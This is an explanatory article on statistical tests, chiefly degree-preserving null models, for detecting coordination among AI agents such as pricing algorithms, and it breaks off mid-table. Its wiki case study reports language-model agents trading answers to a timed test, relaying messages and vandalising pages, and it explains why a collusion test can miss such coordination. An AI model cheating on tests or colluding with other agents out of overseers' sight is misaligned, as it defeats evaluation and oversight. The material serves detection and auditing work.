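# Testing for coordination among AI agents with degree-preserving null models

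## Why agents that act alike may not be acting together

A degree-preserving null model is a statistical tool for judging whether agents that behave alike are connected. An agent here is a program that acts repeatedly and leaves a record, such as a pricing algorithm or a language model that browses and posts on its own. The tool shuffles the record of who acted when but keeps each agent's amount of activity fixed. The shuffled records show how much similarity to expect if no particular agents were linked. Sociologists and ecologists developed the idea to study friendships and bird species. Regulators now face a similar problem with software. Firms let learning algorithms set prices, and these algorithms may keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or instruction to collude. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes this concern.

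Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, let software set their prices hour by hour. Over 1,000 hours, each algorithm raises its price in 170 hours, and both raise their prices in 73 of the same hours. There are at least five possible explanations for this overlap, and a deal to raise prices together is only one form of one of them.

### Five explanations

Two algorithms that raise their prices fairly often will sometimes do so at the same time by chance. If each raises its price in 170 hours out of 1,000, some of those hours will coincide.

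A shared input is a signal that several agents receive, and it can lead them to act alike without coordinating. For example, if the wholesale price of fuel rises at nine o'clock, two pricing programs may both pass the cost on, even though neither has any information about the other.

Agents with shared training, meaning the same vendor, base model or training data, can act alike without coordinating. In a control experiment in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026), researchers separately trained twelve agents to imitate fixed rules, with a different rule for each of three groups. The agents exchanged no messages, shared no parameters and earned no rewards that depended on one another. Given the same input, agents in the same group still agreed at a rate of 0.984. A common rule produces common behaviour mostly when the agents' circumstances are also the same. *Three AI-agents walk into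 a bar* (2026) makes this point for agents that compete for a limited resource. If each agent independently tosses the same weighted coin, their choices are uncorrelated, but if they reason in similar ways from the same recent history, their choices become positively correlated.

Following means that one agent reacts to another and gets no reaction in return. Some companies that sell repricing software to online merchants have built it into their products: *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price in the hope that competitors will come up after it. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges something close to this about Amazon. In the account given by Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026), an algorithm called Nessie predicted when rivals would match a price rise, raised prices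 in those cases, and generated over $1 billion in profit between 2016 and 2018. The rivals needed no knowledge of any of it. (Nessie's choices allegedly rested on a forecast of theirs, so the case already leans towards the next explanation.)

Coordination is mutual adjustment, meaning that each agent's action depends on the others' actions, on messages between them, or on a common plan. Whether a court would call it an agreement is a separate question. *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (Rico, 2026) reports on a proposed class action in California that accuses petrol retailers, including Marathon and Circle K, of keeping prices up through one fuel-pricing system, Kalibrate. The plaintiffs say stations hand over both their pricing decisions and sensitive data on costs and volumes. If that is right, a single vendor supplies a common origin, a common input and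 possibly a common plan, so as many as three of the five explanations apply at once.

An arrow in the table below means "affects".

| Explanation | Diagram | Timing | Which pairs act alike | If A is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A and B, no arrows | Coincidences fall anywhere | Every pair, about as much as its activity implies | B carries on |
| Shared input | signal → A, signal → B | Both act soon after the signal, perhaps with a steady lag | All pairs that receive the signal, even if they cannot observe each other | B carries on |
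| Shared training | origin → A's rule, origin → B's rule | Both act when conditions are alike, or on the same built-in schedule | Pairs with the same origin, even in separate markets | B carries on |
| Following | A → B | B acts after A | Pairs in which B can observe A | B loses its cue; if B goes instead, A carries on |
| Coordination | A ⇄ B, or plan → A and plan → B | Together, in turn, or after a message | Members of the group, more than outsiders with the same inputs and origin | B adjusts, unless a plan fixed in advance still binds it |

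The last column separates the explanations most clearly. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) describes two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both seek thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing and jumping may be the safer choice. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example is the cause. The equivalent test for pricing software is to take program A offline and watch program B. An outsider with only a log of past prices can't run this test, and even someone who could would miss a plan that both programs simply execute, since B would go on executing its half.

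### What a count of coincidences leaves open

The first problem with counting shared hours is that the count depends on activity, the number of hours in which each agent acts. If A acts in *a* hours out of *T* and B in *b*, and they act independently, the expected number of shared hours is *ab*/*T*. For the two petrol stations that is 170 × 170 / 1,000, or 28.9. Over the same 1,000 hours, an unrelated pair that acts in 400 and 300 hours would be expected to share 120, and a pair that acts in 40 and 30 would be expected to share 1.2. So 12 shared hours between the quiet agents is ten times what their activity implies, while 125 between the busy ones is barely more than expected. A list of pairs ranked by raw coincidences would still put the busy pair far ahead.

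A correlation coefficient accounts for how active each agent is. For A and B it is about 0.31, clearly above zero, but it doesn't show what caused the correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are positively correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a travelling theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants, where the food is sometimes bad.

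The figures for the petrol stations are the same as those for the troupe. Suppose the wholesale cost rises in 100 of the 1,000 hours. In those hours each algorithm raises its price with probability 0.8, and in the other 900 with probability 0.1, each independently of the other. The expected number of joint rises is 100 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 in the first set of hours and 900 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9 in the second, for a total of 73. If the algorithms were independent across all 1,000 hours, the expected number would be 28.9. The whole excess comes from the cost of fuel, and there is none within either set of hours. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. But an analyst without cost data sees only the 73 joint rises and the correlation of 0.31, which two algorithms in constant contact could also have produced.

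Timing is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. If B's software reads the wholesale feed an hour later than A's, B will trail A through every cost rise without reading A's price. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people differed in a hidden trait and had no influence on one another. The past behaviour of a person's friends still predicted that person's present behaviour, and the prediction was stronger in one direction than the other, a pattern that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of influence.

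Shalizi and Thomas also argue more generally that Joey's past behaviour predicts his friend Ian's future behaviour whether or not Joey has any effect on Ian. Joey's past behaviour carries information about his hidden traits. Because friends resemble each other, it also carries information about Ian's traits, which shape what Ian does next. Avoiding this problem requires either data on the relevant traits or strong assumptions about how they work. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes cases where people with social ties were similar to begin with from cases where they live in the same surroundings. The counterparts for software are shared training and shared input, though programs, unlike friends, often cannot choose whom they deal with.

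### Keep, shuffle, compare

A null model is a rule for generating random versions of the real record that keep specified features of it. The analyst keeps the features that are not in question, generates many versions, and checks whether the real record is unusual among them.

Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*, illustrate reference models with an imaginary animal, the burbil, which has either a red or an orange nose. To test whether burbils prefer company of their own nose colour, a researcher leaves the network of who associates with whom unchanged, shuffles the colours among the animals 9,999 times, and measures after each shuffle how much burbils of the same colour associate. If the real figure lies beyond nearly all the shuffled ones, nose colour is related to who associates with whom. A second team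 in the example asks only whether burbils associate "at random", and ends up unsure what its result means. Hobson and colleagues prefer the name "reference model" because "null" suggests that the comparison data have no pattern, when they may have plenty.

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested. For the petrol stations, it could be that the hours when one algorithm raises its price are unrelated to the hours when the other does, given how often each raises its price. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if the null hypothesis were true.

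A small example shows how the p-value is calculated. Over 20 hours, agents A and B each raise prices in 5, and 4 of those hours are the same. If A's hours are fixed and B's 5 are equally likely to fall anywhere, there are 15,504 possible sets of hours for B. Of these, 75 share exactly 4 hours with A and one shares all 5, so the probability of sharing at least 4 hours by chance is 76/15,504, or about 0.005.

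The calculation behind the p-value of 0.005 assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Reading it as a 0.5 per cent chance that the two algorithms are unrelated is a mistake that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts near the top of its list of misinterpretations.

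### The configuration model

The configuration model is the standard null model of this kind for an ordinary network of nodes and links. It keeps each node's degree (its number of links) and randomises which nodes are linked.

In *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016), Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues trace degree-preserving null models to 1938, when Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings studied 26 children at a training school for girls in New York State. Each child had named three preferred dining partners. Moreno and Jennings compared the resulting network with seven "chance sociograms" that they had randomised by hand, in which every child still made three choices. The name "configuration model" comes from Béla Bollobás, who called each random pairing of link-ends a configuration while trying to count networks with given degrees. Ecologists separately developed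 a version for tables of species and islands, which is closer to the version needed for a log of agents and hours.

Bollobás's procedure is called stub matching. It cuts every link in half, so that each node has as many loose ends, or stubs, as it had links. It then joins randomly chosen pairs of stubs until none remain. Every node keeps its original degree, but the procedure may join a node to itself or join the same two nodes twice.

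If nodes *i* and *j* have degrees *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ and the network has *m* links, there are 2*m* stubs. Each stub of node *i* is equally likely to be joined to any of the other 2*m* − 1, and *k*ⱼ of those belong to node *j*. Since node *i* has *k*ᵢ stubs, the expected number of links between the two nodes is *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/(2*m* − 1), the exact value given in *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018). In a large network the 1 is negligible, so the formula is usually written as *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m*, as in *Community detection in graphs* (2009).

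In an example network of five agents, A to E, two agents are linked if they have exchanged messages. The links are A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C and B–E. The degrees of A to E are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which gives 10 stubs, two for each of the 5 links.

| Pair | *k*ᵢ*k*ⱼ/2*m* | Exact value | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A–D | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| C–D | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0 |
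| D–E | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |

An investigator might make a good deal of the fact that A and B, the two best-connected agents, are in touch. The model expects one link there already. In fact, if self-links and double links are out of the question, only two networks have these degrees. The other one has D and E in each other's places, and A–B is present in both. The degrees force that link, so its presence is no evidence of anything. A link between D and E would have been another matter, at a ninth of the expected number. (These are expected numbers and not probabilities, because stub matching can join a pair more than once. Of the 945 ways to pair ten stubs, only 144 give a network here without self-links or doubles.)

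### What a rejection means

Statisticians reject the null model when the real data lie far outside its range. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) uses the configuration model to look for a pronounced centre in a network. It rightly takes a rejection to show only that the centre is stronger than in randomised networks with the same degrees, not why it is stronger.

In the petrol station example, a null model that keeps only each algorithm's activity would give between 20 and 38 shared hours in about nineteen shuffles out of twenty. The record has 73. The p-value is tiny, and the rejection is correct because the hours are related. But in the example as constructed, the algorithms have no contact with each other, and the relationship comes entirely from fuel costs. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a p-value tests all the model's assumptions together, and a small one does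 not identify which assumption failed. The only explanation this null model included was chance, so rejecting it rules out chance but none of the other four explanations. A rejection would point to coordination only if the model already included the cost changes, the common origins and any one-way following.

Neuroscientists had this argument in the 2000s, after one group found certain small wiring patterns in neuronal networks more often than the configuration model predicted. According to Fosdick and colleagues, critics replied that the model ignored the spatial structure of brains, and the dispute led to null models that include it. Hespanhol and Aswani make a related complaint about tests for collusion in pricing in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (2020). Earlier tests assumed that honest competitors set exactly optimal prices, but real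 competitors make errors, so the tests raised too many false alarms. Hespanhol and Aswani's null hypothesis instead allows for approximate competition. Their alternative hypothesis is just "Otherwise", so rejecting the null indicates only that the behavior doesn't fit approximate competition, and tests of this sort can show little more than that.

The result of a coordination test also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) examined the logs of a small German wiki that thousands of language-model agents had turned into a message board. It tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than they would if the names on the edits were shuffled. The first run gave a p-value of about 0.0005. But the program had collected only pairs of edits by different agents, 2,286,667 of them, and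 then measured what share of those pairs were by different agents. That share was 100 per cent, so shuffling the names could hardly do anything except lower it. Rebuilding the pairs without regard to names gave a result that was still significant, but in the opposite direction. Different agents made up about 89 per cent of the pairs, and shuffling the names raised that share. Edits by the same agent therefore clustered together more than chance would predict, even though the agents had passed messages in 4,320 of the edits.

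## Turning activity logs into a table of agents and occasions

Most activity logs are lists of events, each with a time, a name and a description of what happened. A degree-preserving test needs a table with one row for each agent and one column for each occasion, which can be an hour, a web page, a product or a market. The cell *x*ᵢₜ is 1 if agent *i* acted on occasion *t* and 0 otherwise. The sum of a row is the agent's activity, or degree, and the sum of a column is the occasion total, the number of agents that acted on that occasion. The overlap of agents *i* and *j* is the number of occasions on which both acted, Σₜ *x*ᵢₜ*x*ⱼₜ.

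The log alone rarely determines what should be a row, a column or a 1, so the analyst has to decide. The shuffle holds the resulting totals fixed, so these decisions affect which results look surprising.

### Agents

The German wiki that Murtuza studied shows how much the table depends on what is counted as an agent. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) recounts that agents were trading answers to a timed test there in mid-2026. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) counts 14,591 edits under 3,103 user names and from 14,277 internet addresses. The average row holds 4.7 edits if each name is an agent but only 1.02 if each address is, and an agent that acts once can hardly overlap with anyone. But the agents chose their names freely, and one run of the test could use several. On a single day, 18 names made of "Sep13WatcherX" and a random number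 appeared within 3.4 hours, with one edit each.

Lütje also estimated the number of runs. The test gave each run a made-up calendar date, and many agents put the date in their names. If *n* runs draw their dates at random from 365, the expected number of different dates is 365 × (1 − (1 − 1/365)ⁿ). The names contained 332 different dates, which corresponds to about 876 runs, or nearly 17 edits per run. Other assumptions give 800 to 1,400 runs. Even at the highest estimate, a table by name has more than twice as many rows as there were runs.

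The analyst must also decide which agents belong in the table. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) started from 3,099 names on the same wiki and kept the 1,201 that had written on pages about the test. They excluded, among others, a group of 753 that had spent one evening posting links and were not taking the test.

Splitting one agent into two rows can produce false evidence of coordination. Suppose a program acts in 20 of 100 hours and posts everything under both of its account names. If each account has its own row, the two rows overlap in 20 hours, compared with the 20 × 20/100 = 4 expected if they were independent, so one program looks like two coordinating agents. Merging several agents into one row hides any coordination among them. A table with one row per petrol chain can be used to investigate coordination between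 rival chains, but not among a single chain's franchisees.

Pricing data may not even show which petrol stations use an algorithm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no adoption dates for German stations, so they inferred them from sudden shifts in behaviour, including how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival's change. This was reasonable for estimating how the software affected profit margins. But a coordination test that chose its rows this way would start with stations selected partly because they react to rivals.

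### Actions

An edit to a wiki is a fairly clear action, but the analyst still has to decide which edits to count. Lütje found that 1,772 of the edits added no text, and that one runaway loop made 1,769 edits in fourteen minutes. Defining an action is harder for a pricing algorithm, which always has a price posted. If posting a price counts as acting, every cell holds a 1 and shuffling can't change the table, so the action has to be something the algorithm does only some of the time.

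The table below gives invented prices, in cents per litre, for two petrol stations over eight hours.

| Hour | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 179 | 179 | 177 | 185 | 185 | 183 | 183 | 188 |
| B | 180 | 180 | 178 | 178 | 178 | 184 | 184 | 182 | 188 |

An action could be any price change, an increase, or an undercut, which is a cut to below the rival's price an hour earlier. The expected overlap between two agents is the product of their activities divided by eight, the number of hours.

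| Action | A's activity | B's activity | Expected overlap | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Increase | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Undercut | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

Eight hours are far too few to test anything, but the direction of the result already depends on which events count. The stations coincide less often than expected when all price changes count, but twice as often as expected when only increases do. A table of increases is better for checking whether stations raise prices together, and a table of undercuts for checking whether they compete at the same times.

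Regulation can determine how to divide a log into occasions. Until the end of March 2026, German petrol stations changed prices more than 20 times a day, in seven or eight cycles, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). Since 1 April, the law has let them raise prices only once a day, at noon, but cut them as often as they like. Under the new rule, they change prices six to seven times a day, according to *12-Uhr-Regel* in the trade magazine Autohaus.

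A station that uses its one increase every day for 30 days makes 30 increases and about 180 to 210 price changes in all. Any two such stations raise their prices at the same 30 noons because the law allows increases only then, so a table of increases cannot show whether they coordinate their timing. A table of cuts would still work, and a table of increases above a certain size might. Data from before and after 1 April need separate tables, and the rule may change again. The Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reports that most participants in a ministry roundtable favoured abolishing it.

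One event can also count as several actions. For example, every undercut is also a price change. Recording each kind of action separately is safer than giving each event a single label. Murtuza first labelled each wiki edit by the first rule it matched in a list. Most edits were labelled by a broad rule near the top, for edits made soon after another agent's edit on the same page, which left four rarer categories with no edits.

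### Occasions

An occasion should be wide enough for the agents to have a chance to act and narrow enough that two agents acting in the same one is informative. In the eight-hour example, two-hour occasions would give A a price change in all four columns. B's overlap with A would then equal the number of occasions in which B acted, no matter when B acted.

The overlap also depends on where the boundaries between occasions fall. A raises its price in hours 4 and 8, and B in hours 5 and 8. If the two-hour occasions start at hour 1, hours 4 and 5 fall in different columns and the overlap is 1. If they start at hour 2, hours 4 and 5 share a column and the overlap is 2.

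Agents may also differ in when they can act. Brown and MacKay (*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, 2019) collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers over 77 weeks. Two retailers changed prices at all hours, one only in the early morning, and two mainly just after midnight on Sundays. The most active retailer made 1.89 price changes per product per day, and the least active made 0.01.

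An hourly table can make the two Sunday retailers look coordinated because their software had no opportunity to act in most of the hours it counts. Suppose each retailer changes the price of some product in 10 of the 77 weeks. Those weeks contain 12,936 hours, so the overlap expected by chance is 10 × 10/12,936, or about 0.008, and one shared Sunday looks like a 129-fold excess. With weeks as occasions, the expected overlap is 100/77, or about 1.3, so one shared Sunday is slightly fewer than expected.

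Even customers of the same vendor can react at different speeds. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe a repricing service that charges $249 a month for reactions within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly ones.

Sometimes the law sets the occasion. Petrol stations in Western Australia have to update their prices simultaneously once a day, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026). Each day is a natural column there, because no station can react to another's update until the next day. For Germany's noon rule, the column should start a little before 12:00, so that it doesn't separate a station that acted at 11:58 from one that acted at 12:01. In the rule's first month, deviations from it made up less than 3 per cent of price changes, and well over 90 per cent of those deviations fell between 11:30 and 12:30, according to a government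 answer published by the Bundestag.

Converting the log into hourly data can create false actions or hide real ones. The German price files record only changes, each with a time stamp. In *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, Siemroth (2026) carried each price forward until the next change and then calculated a time-weighted average for every hour. This method is sensible for studying price levels but poor for finding actions. Siemroth notes that it smooths out short peaks and troughs. If a station goes from 180 to 184 cents at 10:45, its hourly averages are 180, 181 and 184, so one increase looks like two. A rise at 10:10 that the station reverses at 10:40 looks like a small increase followed by a small cut an hour later. The analyst should identify actions from the original time stamps before sorting them into hours.

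### A table or a network of responses

A table of agents and occasions doesn't record the order in which agents act within an occasion. An analyst can keep that order by building a directed network instead, with an arrow from agent A to agent B each time B acts within a set period after A. Each agent has two degrees, the number of arrows going out and the number coming in.

In the eight-hour example, B changes its price one hour after A does in hours 2, 5 and 7, and A changes its price one hour after B does in hours 3, 6 and 8. Six of the nine price changes therefore come one hour after a change by the rival. The hourly table does not show this pattern, and its overlap of 1 against an expected 2.5 makes the stations look as if they are avoiding each other. A table is enough to test whether agents act at the same time, but the analyst needs the arrows to test whether they respond to each other.

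Arrows need a comparison too, since a busy agent will often act soon after someone else by chance. Brown and MacKay took 348 price changes by one of the Sunday retailers and looked at what the two fastest retailers did with the same product over the next 72 hours. They compared these weeks with weeks in which the Sunday retailer could have changed the price but didn't. After a change, one fast retailer made about 0.8 extra price changes, against an average of 5.7, and the other made 0.3 extra, against an average of 0.9. Neither had made extra changes in the two days beforehand, which is evidence against a shared shock. These results are good evidence that the fast retailers followed the Sunday retailer, but the comparison doesn't test whether the Sunday retailer reacted to them.

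### The shuffle test on the wiki

In the wiki test, Murtuza treated each user name as an agent, each saved edit as an action and each page as an occasion. Two edits formed a candidate pair if they were on the same page and no more than 24 hours apart. The statistic was the share of candidate pairs in which the two edits came from different agents.

The shuffle keeps the page and time of every edit and randomly reassigns the agents' names among the edits. This preserves the number of edits by each agent and on each page. It does not preserve the number of different pages each agent edited, which is how a table of ones and zeros measures an agent's activity. If an agent made ten edits on one page, the shuffle will usually spread them over many pages.

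Murtuza's first run was circular because it used only cross-agent pairs. Suppose a page has four edits, by agents X, X, Y and Z, all on the same day. They form six pairs, of which five are cross-agent. The faulty program discards the X–X pair, so 100 per cent of the remaining pairs are cross-agent. When it shuffles the names, the two X's land on the discarded pair only one time in six. Otherwise they land on one of the five remaining pairs, and the cross-agent share drops to 80 per cent. With ten such pages, each shuffled separately, the chance that all of them stay at 100 per cent is one in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. The test would therefore give a tiny p-value even if no agents had coordinated.

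The fix is to collect candidate pairs using only pages and times, and to check the agents' names afterwards, in the same way for the real record and every shuffle. On the example page, this gives six pairs, and the real share and every shuffled share are five out of six. Murtuza discovered the error because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly equaled the number of candidate pairs.

The corrected test left out a few very busy pages and agents with fewer than five edits. Of 27,162 pairs, 24,052 (88.55 per cent) were cross-agent, fewer than chance would produce. The two-sided p-value, which counts deviations in either direction, was 2/2,001, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles allow. The direction and p-value were the same at every minimum number of edits that Murtuza tried.

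| Minimum edits per agent | Candidate pairs | Cross-agent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% |

Murtuza's explanation is that agents often make several edits in a row to a page they are working on, and that the more prolific ones return to their own pages more often.

### Why the test missed the messages

Murtuza flagged 4,320 edits as communication, 31.6 per cent of the total. A first search for words like "message" and "reply" had found only 33. The agents instead used "relay", "cohort", "confirmed" and "timer", and a check of 132 flagged edits found at least one such term in each. Despite this much communication, the test for coordination points the other way.

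Part of the answer is that an agent making ten edits in a row creates 45 same-agent pairs, while a message and its reply create one cross-agent pair. A message that another agent reads without replying creates none. The five-edit minimum also removed most agents, leaving 606 of 3,102. Lütje found that 43 per cent of names made exactly one edit, and a message board would attract agents that leave one useful answer and don't return.

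The more serious problem is that the statistic could hardly rise above the value expected by chance. If agent *i* made *n*ᵢ of the *N* edits, the expected cross-agent share after shuffling is 1 − Σ*n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − 1)/(*N*(*N* − 1)). The corrected test covered 6,467 edits by 606 agents. If each had made the same number, the expected share would be about 99.85 per cent, or all but 41 of the 27,162 pairs. The real record had 3,110 same-agent pairs. Unequal numbers of edits would lower the expected share, but with this many agents chance alone produces mostly cross-agent pairs. Coordination could therefore raise the share very little, whereas ordinary editing sessions could lower it a great deal. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power to detect cross-agent clustering. The result is good evidence of editing sessions but almost no evidence about whether particular agents worked together.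 Testing that would require measuring the overlap between particular pairs of agents.

### Hub pages and the order of filtering

The eight very busy pages that Murtuza left out were generic ones, such as the welcome page. Including them raised the number of candidate pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share to 95.17 per cent. These eight pages, out of 2,655, would have supplied 95 per cent of the pairs, because *n* edits to a page can form up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A page with 10 edits has at most 45 pairs, but the welcome page had 2,327 edits, which could have formed 2.7 million pairs if they had all fallen within one day.

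A hub occasion is one on which a large share of agents act, each regardless of what the others do. The German petrol market has had one every day since April. If all of its roughly 15,000 stations raise their prices at noon, the column for that occasion adds one overlap to each of about 112 million pairs of stations.

Removing hub pages from the whole analysis is also a mistake. Murtuza did this at first and lost the welcome page, which the agents had vandalised and the wiki's moderator had restored at least nine times. The corrected program leaves hub pages out of the pair test but keeps them in the rest of the analysis.

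Murtuza made a similar mistake with inactive agents by dropping them before matching edits to the moderator's deletions. This removed every page that only inactive agents had edited, along with many of the cases of interest, in which an agent appeared only once and restored a deleted page. The corrected program determines what each edit did using all 13,692 edits, then applies the filters. The filters can also affect one another. An agent with five edits, four of them on the welcome page, meets a five-edit minimum but has only one edit left after the hub pages are removed.

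### Checks on a finished table

A reviewer who has the log and the program can run most of the following checks in an afternoon. Several of the checks come from Murtuza's paper, which includes an eight-point checklist for studies of this kind.

- Add up the row totals and the column totals. Both sums should equal the number of 1s in the table, before and after every filter.
- Rebuild the table with another reasonable definition of the agent, such as chains instead of stations. If the result disappears, the analyst needs an argument for the first definition.
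- Shift the boundaries of the occasions by half their width, then halve and double the width.
- Compare the observed count with the largest value it could take. If they are equal, look for a circular step.
- Shuffle the names in the log once, treat the result as real data, and run the whole program on it, including the step that builds the pairs. Do this 100 times. About five runs should give a p-value below 0.05, while a circular program will give one nearly every time.
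- Calculate *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for each column, where *n* is the occasion total, or the number of edits if the test pairs edits. If a few columns supply most of the pairs, run the test with and without them.
- Report which direction the result points in. A tiny two-sided p-value can mean less contact than chance would produce.
- Look at actual values when joining files, and treat an unexplained zero as a bug. Murtuza's program at first matched none of 5,217 deletions to a page, because one file put the wiki's name before each page title and the other did not. Fixing this matched 3,969.
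- Read a sample of the events behind the 1s, especially those that the weakest rules picked out.
- List every field in the source files before inferring anything indirectly. Murtuza spent some time trying to guess which edits had restored deleted pages, and then found that the wiki data already had a field for it, which identified 62 of them.

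## Choosing what the shuffled data must keep

A finished table has two sets of totals: how many occasions each agent acted on, and how many agents acted on each occasion. The analyst has to decide which of these totals the shuffled tables should keep. *Pattern detection in bipartite networks* (Neal, Cadieux and colleagues, 2023) reviews the options from ecology, economics, sociology and other fields. Every null model keeps the size of the table, most also keep the number of 1s, and stricter ones keep one or both sets of totals. To test whether two agents overlap unusually often, the analyst has to keep at least the agent totals, since busy agents overlap often anyway. The harder decision is whether to keep the occasion totals too.

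### Fifty sellers with no contact

Suppose 50 online sellers let software set their prices for 1,000 hours. In each of 100 hours, news about costs reaches all of them, and each seller changes its price with probability 0.4. In each of the other 900 hours, the probability is 1/15. No seller's software reacts to any other seller.

Each seller makes about 100 × 0.4 + 900 × 1/15 = 100 price changes. Two sellers both change prices in about 100 × 0.4² = 16 of the news hours and 900 × (1/15)² = 4 of the others, or about 20 hours in total. Under a good null model, an overlap of 20 hours should be ordinary, even though the analyst has only the table and doesn't know when the news arrived.

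### Keeping only each agent's activity

The simplest one-margin null is the hypergeometric model. It holds one agent's hours fixed and lets the other agent's hours fall anywhere with equal probability. Let *N* be the number of occasions, *d* and *d*′ the activities of the two agents, and C(*a*, *b*) the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The probability that the overlap *X* equals *x* is

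P(*X* = *x*) = C(*d*, *x*) × C(*N* − *d*, *d*′ − *x*) / C(*N*, *d*′).

The mean and variance are

mean = *dd*′/*N*

variance = (*dd*′/*N*) × (*N* − *d*)(*N* − *d*′) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

For two sellers with 100 price changes each, the mean overlap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.85. An overlap of 20 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, with a p-value of about 0.001. The model therefore produces a false positive for two unrelated sellers.

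It would do the same for most of the other pairs. At a 5 per cent threshold, 16 shared hours are enough to flag a pair, and about nine in ten pairs reach that number. The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution against chance findings, divides the threshold by the number of pairs, 1,225. A pair then needs 23 shared hours to be flagged, and about a quarter of the pairs still have that many. The correction accounts for testing many pairs, but it doesn't fix a mean that is wrong for all of them.

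In *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010) used the hypergeometric model to build networks that link two nodes only if their overlap passes the test after a correction for the number of tests. They knew about the problem with occasion totals and handled it differently in each of their three examples.

Researchers studying 500 American stocks over 748 trading days subtracted the average return of all the stocks from each stock's return before classifying it as up or down. The number of stocks classified as up then varied only moderately from day to day, and the researchers judged the hypergeometric model good enough. An analyst of pricing software could try something similar by counting only price changes that differ from the market's average change.

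One analysis of 66 genomes and 4,873 gene families grouped the families by how many genomes contained them, then tested each group separately. All the columns in a group had the same total, so there was no variation in totals to ignore. This works less well when the groups are small. The 100 news hours in the seller example would have roughly 20 different totals, leaving about five hours per group.

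Tumminello and colleagues' third example linked films that shared actors. The actors had appeared in between 1 and 247 films, and grouping them by number of films would have left groups too small to test. They ignored this variation and warned readers to expect some false links.

The bipartite partial configuration model, or BiPCM, also keeps only activity, but keeps it on average instead of exactly. ("Bipartite" refers to a network with two kinds of node, here agents and occasions, which contains the same information as the table.) Saracco, Straka and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks*, describe it along with several related models. An agent with activity *d* acts on each occasion with probability *d*/*N*, independently of everything else. Two agents therefore share any given occasion with probability *dd*′/*N*², and their overlap has a binomial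 distribution:

P(*X* = *x*) = C(*N*, *x*) × (*dd*′/*N*²)ˣ × (1 − *dd*′/*N*²)ᴺ⁻ˣ

mean = *dd*′/*N*

variance = (*dd*′/*N*) × (1 − *dd*′/*N*²).

The mean for the two sellers is still 10, but the standard deviation rises to 3.15 because the sellers' activity now varies between random tables. The p-value for 20 shared hours is about 0.003, so this model gives a false alarm too.

### Keeping the occasion totals as well

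A two-margin null also keeps the number of agents that acted on each occasion. If 20 sellers changed their prices in one of the news hours, every shuffled table also has 20 sellers changing prices in that hour, though not always the same 20. Sellers therefore overlap in the news hours as often, on average, in the shuffled tables as in the real one. Keeping occasion totals thus accounts for a shock that reaches every agent alike, even if the analyst doesn't know what the shock was.

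Keeping the totals doesn't account for shocks that reach only some agents. If a supplier regularly sends notices to ten of the 50 sellers and all ten change their prices each time, the shuffled tables spread those changes across all 50 sellers, so the ten look linked. It can also hide coordination, because a plan that all 50 sellers follow raises the totals just as news does.

The exact two-margin null treats every table of 0s and 1s with the right row and column totals as equally likely. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, give an example small enough to write out. Three agents, A, B and C, act on 1, 1 and 2 occasions, and the three occasions have totals of 1, 1 and 2. Only five tables fit:

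| Table | A acts on | B acts on | C acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
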